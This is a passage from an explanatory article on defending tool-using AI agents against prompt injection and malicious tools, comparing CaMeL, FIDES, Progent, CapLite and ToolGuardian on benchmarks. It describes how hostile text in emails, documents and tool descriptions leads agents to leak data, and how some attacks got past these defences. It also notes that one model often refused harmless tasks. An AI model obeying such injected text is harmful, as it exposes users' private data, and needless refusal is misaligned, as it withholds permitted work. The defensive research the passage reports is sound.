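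An agent that follows the rule can also still cause harm. If it reads strangers' text and can post in public, it may publish whatever a stranger tells it to, even if it has no private data. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and as a supplement to least privilege. A weather lookup tool that holds an unnecessary token for the company's files would still be a problem in a session that followed the rule.

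### Counting the paths through an agent

Suppose an office agent has seven tools. Three bring in outside text: a support inbox, a web page reader and a collector of customer reviews. Two read private data: a customer database and a file store. Two can send data out: an email tool and a tool that posts in a chat channel shared with a partner company. To steal data through text, an attacker needs one tool of each kind, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 complete paths.

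If an employee adds a tool that looks up local events, the agent has four sources of outside text and 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. The new tool adds four paths, as many as the support inbox does, although the office would hardly notice if the tool broke.

The office could instead split the work between two sessions. One would have the four text sources and the two sending tools but no private data, which gives 4 × 0 × 2 = 0 paths. The other would have the private data and the sending tools but no outside text, which gives 0 × 2 × 2 = 0 paths. The office would still use all seven original tools and the new one.

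This works only if nothing passes between the sessions. If the first session writes a summary of customer reviews and the second one reads it, any of the four text sources may have influenced that summary, and all 16 paths are open again. A shared folder or memory would have the same effect. People can easily miss such a connection, as Cline's developers did with the build files their bot's job shared with another job.

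The number of paths is more useful for comparing two designs of the same agent than for measuring risk, because it shows which tools complete the most paths and where a separation would remove them. It gives a path from a public inbox to the customer database the same weight as one from a trusted forecasting service to a folder of lunch menus. The paths also aren't independent, since all 16 require the same model to obey hostile text, and an effective check on outgoing email would block eight of them. The count also leaves out attackers who steal a token or run code on the user's machine, so a company with no complete paths could still have lost its data in the Drift theft.

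### Which controls would have limited which incidents

Few of these controls were in place during the attacks, so most of the table is inferred from how each attack worked. "Reported" means that a company or its investigators described the effect. The last two rows are researchers' demonstrations.

| Incident | Control | Effect on the damage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, email accounts | A token for one account only | The thief couldn't read colleagues' mail | Reported |
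| Drift, Cloudflare's support cases | A token limited to contacts and new enquiries | The thief couldn't have exported the cases | Inference |
| Vercel | Making stored values unreadable | Values marked "sensitive" appear to have stayed protected | Reported |
| Vercel | Revoking all of Context.ai's tokens when it found the intrusion in March | The thief would have lost this route into the employee's Google account, unless they had already used it | Inference |
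| Mittwald | Tokens limited to one project | Each stolen token would have exposed one project, where some could open many | Inference |
| Cline | A publishing credential that expired quickly | The credential that the developers missed would probably have stopped working before February 17 | Inference |
| postmark-mcp | An inventory and prompt removal | Users could have stopped the copying soon after Koi's report, but would already have lost some email | Inference |
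| Fake cryptocurrency helpers | A sandbox with no access to browsers, wallets or the clipboard | The malware would have had little to steal | Inference |
| GitHub's MCP server | A token for the public repository only | The agent couldn't have opened the private repositories | Inference |
| Weather server and bank balance | Separate sessions for the two servers | The weather server's text couldn't have made the model read the balance | Inference |

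## Preventing untrusted text from steering tool calls

Putting the weather server and the bank in separate sessions would have protected the balance, but some tasks need outside text and valuable tools together. If a user asks an agent to answer an email using a shared document, text from the document has to go into the reply. CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and ToolGuardian allow such tasks and use software outside the model to decide which tool calls go ahead. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent should limit the damage even if the model tries to follow a hostile instruction in the document.

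Filters try to catch hostile text before the model acts on it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that many filter-based defences have failed in tests where attackers adapted to them. Filters can still reduce the number of successful attacks, as Anthropic's probes did, but any hostile text they miss reaches a model with access to all its tools.

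### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's idea, in which one model decides what to do and never reads outsiders' text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain the mechanism and test it on newer models. Their co-author Ilia Shumailov also helped create CaMeL.

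Suppose a client, Maria, has emailed to ask for a delivery date, and the user tells the agent to draft a reply from the shared project plan. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not Maria's email or the project plan. It writes a short program that fetches both, has the second model write an answer from them, and saves the answer as a draft to Maria.
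2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email and the plan under labels, so the program can pass them along without the planning model reading them.
3. The second model, which CaMeL's designers call *quarantined*, reads both texts and writes the answer. It can't call any tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from, so it can tell that the answer draws on the plan. Before each tool call it checks this record against a security policy. A policy might forbid sending text from an internal document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

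If a stranger hides an instruction in the project plan to email them the company's client list, it may affect the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that opens the client list or emails the stranger. The stranger can still introduce errors into the draft, such as a promise with the wrong date.

If the program contains alternatives, such as asking a colleague when the plan gives no date, hostile text can also influence which one runs, but it can't add new ones.

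### Tests of CaMeL on newer models

Most research on these designs uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency, with hostile instructions planted in what the tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents, then ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each of five models.

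On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Older models account for most of the difference. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but only from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5, which often refused harmless tasks in this test. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL helps it. Testing current models against an adaptive attacker like Shade would be more useful.

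The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent put outside text into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the first as its user. The second agent's planning model therefore read the hostile text as a request. Passing outside text through a separate channel stopped all of these attacks. Any integration that is itself an agent could create the same problem, even if both agents use CaMeL.

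These tests used no security policies, so they measure only the protection that comes from fixing the plan. In a real deployment, someone would also have to write policies for the tools. The interpreter that enforces those policies also has a known gap. It can treat a value as trusted even when untrusted text determined it indirectly, by affecting which part of the program ran.

CaMeL also makes agents less capable. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, it lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures on the two benchmarks happened because CaMeL commits to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if the project plan says only that the delivery date is in a separate schedule, an ordinary agent opens the schedule, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if the planning model allowed for this.

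### FIDES labels information

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent adjust its plan as it works. FIDES gives every piece of data one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, the people who may read a summary of both are

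{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dana} = {Ben, Carl}.

Software checks these labels before each tool call. Under one basic policy, the agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted text has influenced that action. Under another, the agent may send data only to people allowed to read that data.

Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. The planning model can still read the hidden text, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the first policy then blocks consequential actions from that point on.

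The planning model can often avoid this by asking a quarantined model for an answer in a fixed form. For example, it might ask whether any of today's emails requests a meeting and accept only "yes" or "no". A hostile email could produce the wrong answer, but a one-word answer can't contain an instruction to send money.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o, so their figures are dated. An ordinary agent allowed 152 attacks to succeed. With its policy checks on, FIDES allowed none, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Without them, it allowed 21, so hiding the untrusted text wasn't enough by itself.

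The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance lost to the checks in three of the four settings. It did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks, partly because GPT-4o had trouble working with hidden text. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel result rose from 41% to 68%.

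FIDES requires someone to label the data that each tool returns and choose a policy for each tool. No attacks succeeded in this test, but the researchers had marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company doesn't know in advance where hostile text will appear, and if it wrongly marks a field as trusted, FIDES won't protect it from text in that field.

The labels can also reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, counted approvals on AgentDojo using OpenAI's 2025 model o3-mini. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks. Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when planning, completed 59.1% of the tasks without any approvals,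 compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

Safeguards that ask a person for approval rely on that person to stop a hostile action. Anthropic's paid testers usually failed to do so, though people might answer more carefully if they were asked less often.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES on May 20 as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that also cover GitHub Copilot's command-line program and MCP, and includes the attack on GitHub's MCP server as an example.

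### Progent checks each call against a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. A policy is a list of rules, each specifying a tool and the values the agent may give it. The checker blocks any call that no rule allows.

For the reply to Maria, a language model would read the user's request and write a policy something like this:

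| Tool | Allowed only if |
|---|---|
| Search email | The sender is Maria |
| Open document | The document is the project plan |
| Save draft | The recipient is Maria |

The agent then works normally, and its model reads the project plan, including any hostile text. If the text leads the model to try to email the client list to a stranger, the checker finds no rule for sending email and returns an error. The agent can still write the draft.

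The policy can change during the task. If the project plan refers to a separate schedule, the model that writes the policy can propose a rule for opening it. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

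meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that someone chose earlier. Hostile text can persuade the model to propose a dangerous rule, but the rule has no effect until it is approved.

Progent's rules check the values in a tool call but not where those values came from. If Maria can edit the project plan, she might plant an instruction in it to include internal prices in the reply. The policy would allow any draft addressed to Maria, so the prices could end up in it if the agent could read them. CaMeL's fixed plan would not have opened the price list, and one of its security policies could stop internal text from going to her.

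### Results for Progent

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed policy expansion in this test to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the policy changes needed approval.

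On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the model that wrote the policy mistook them for tools the task needed. This weakness matters for peripheral integrations because an attacker who publishes a plugin also writes its name and description. Manually written rules stopped these attacks too.

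*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text may cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver detects any loosening, so the second problem is mainly a risk when someone approves changes without reading them. The first is harder to answer because a solver can show that one policy is stricter than another, but not that either is right for the task.

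### When a small model writes its own rules

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) repeated the AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and Progent in November 2026. They used 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small enough to be plausible choices for a cheap or local agent. In each test, the same model ran the agent and wrote its program or policy. The researchers were promoting a rival design, CapLite, but kept the original algorithms and prompts.

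A *token* is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which developers measure and charge for a model's work.

| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

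CaMeL more than tripled token use and Progent more than doubled it. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that use prompts or filters.

With Progent, the model could write a rule that was too permissive, and attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. With CaMeL, the model could write a program that didn't run, which happened in 68% of one model's runs. The task then failed, but the attacker usually gained nothing.

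Larger models weren't better at writing Progent's policies. In one model family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models were easier to trick and their policies didn't make up for it. Shi and colleagues got their much better result with GPT-4o writing the policies. A company with a small, cheap agent might therefore do better to have a stronger model write its policies.

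CapLite avoids the problem by using ordinary software, not a model, to derive the rules from each tool's specification. The agent can send, pay or change something only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that determines what the action affects. None of the 13,935 attacks in the main test succeeded.

This would work for the reply to Maria, because the user named her. If the user had asked for a reply to "whoever wrote about the delivery", the name would appear only in the inbox, and CapLite would have to ask the user. Such questions counted as failures in the tests, but most of CapLite's failures had another cause, usually an incomplete plan from a small model.

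### Hostile tools and ToolGuardian

CaMeL and FIDES assume that the tools are trustworthy and that only the data they fetch may be malicious. Kolluri and colleagues state that tool poisoning is outside the scope of both. The planning model reads every tool's description, so a poisoned description could influence the plan itself.

Text from Croce and South's weather server reached the model through a prompt template that the user had chosen, so CaMeL would probably have treated it as part of the user's request and planned to read the bank balance. A policy against sending bank data to the weather server could still have prevented the leak, if someone had written one.

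*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that a tool may be malicious. Before anyone uses a tool, the system examines its description, what it does to the computer while running, its effects in a simulated environment and, where available, its source code. The system turns the findings into simple facts, such as "contacts the network", and a solver applies written rules to these facts to decide whether to admit, restrict or reject the tool.

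ToolGuardian applies a second set of rules to each call, based on the task and the earlier calls. For example, a weather lookup may contact the internet to get a forecast, but not after the agent has read sensitive files. The rules also allow the agent to use a database tool and a tool that updates GitHub projects, but block it from using them in sequence to copy customer records to GitHub.

There is much less evidence for ToolGuardian than for the other designs. In July 2026 the researchers tested it on 16 tools, half of them malicious versions of real ones. Without access to the tools' source code, it rejected six of the eight malicious tools and restricted the other two, but it also restricted all eight harmless ones. With the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. One of those two harmless tools controlled a computer's terminal, a legitimate job that requires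 dangerous abilities.

ToolGuardian correctly classified all 20 test scenarios, which covered individual tool calls and sequences of calls. The scenarios were designed together with the rules, so this result mainly shows that the rules worked as intended. The evaluation did not include AgentDojo or measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

The solver added almost no computing time. The main burden was the expert work of writing the rules, deciding on exceptions and checking the results. One set of rules can cover many tools, but an organisation would still have to examine each new tool, and it may not think that worthwhile for a helper that formats the weekly update.

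### Tasks that must act on outside text

A user may ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The email then has to determine which tools the agent uses, which these designs try to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on tool output in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its chat tasks, but in only 5.0% of its office tasks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. When FIDES blocked such tasks, the researchers considered the failures intended behavior.

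Each design can allow some such tasks with a person's approval. With Progent, the user can approve the extra permissions that the to-do list requires. Prudentia lets the user *endorse* the email, which makes its text trusted. The agent can then complete a ten-item list after one approval, where it might otherwise have needed ten. However, a user who overlooks a hostile line in a long email also approves that line.

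The restrictions should be much less of a drawback when a job is always the same. Cline's issue-sorting bot had to read a title and choose a category. Under a fixed plan, a quarantined model could have picked the category from a short list, and a hostile title could not have triggered a command. Many peripheral tools have similarly narrow jobs. An organisation could strictly control these tools and give more freedom to the assistant that handles its staff's varied requests.

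### Attacks that avoid the check

These designs protect only the actions that pass through their checks. They can't stop a thief who uses a stolen token directly, as at Salesloft and Mittwald, or malware that runs before the agent's first tool call, as with the fake cryptocurrency helpers. Sandboxes and tokens with narrow permissions are the relevant controls in those cases.

Progent can also miss calls to tools that are built into the agent. Developers can install it without changing an existing agent by routing the agent's traffic through a separate program, but that program can't check built-in tools. To cover those, they have to add Progent to the agent's own code.

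A dishonest tool can also do something other than what the agent requested. With postmark-mcp, for example, the call would have contained only the intended recipient's address, so a checker would have approved it. ToolGuardian's simulated run might have revealed that the tool secretly copied emails to the package's author, but only if someone had tested the altered version.
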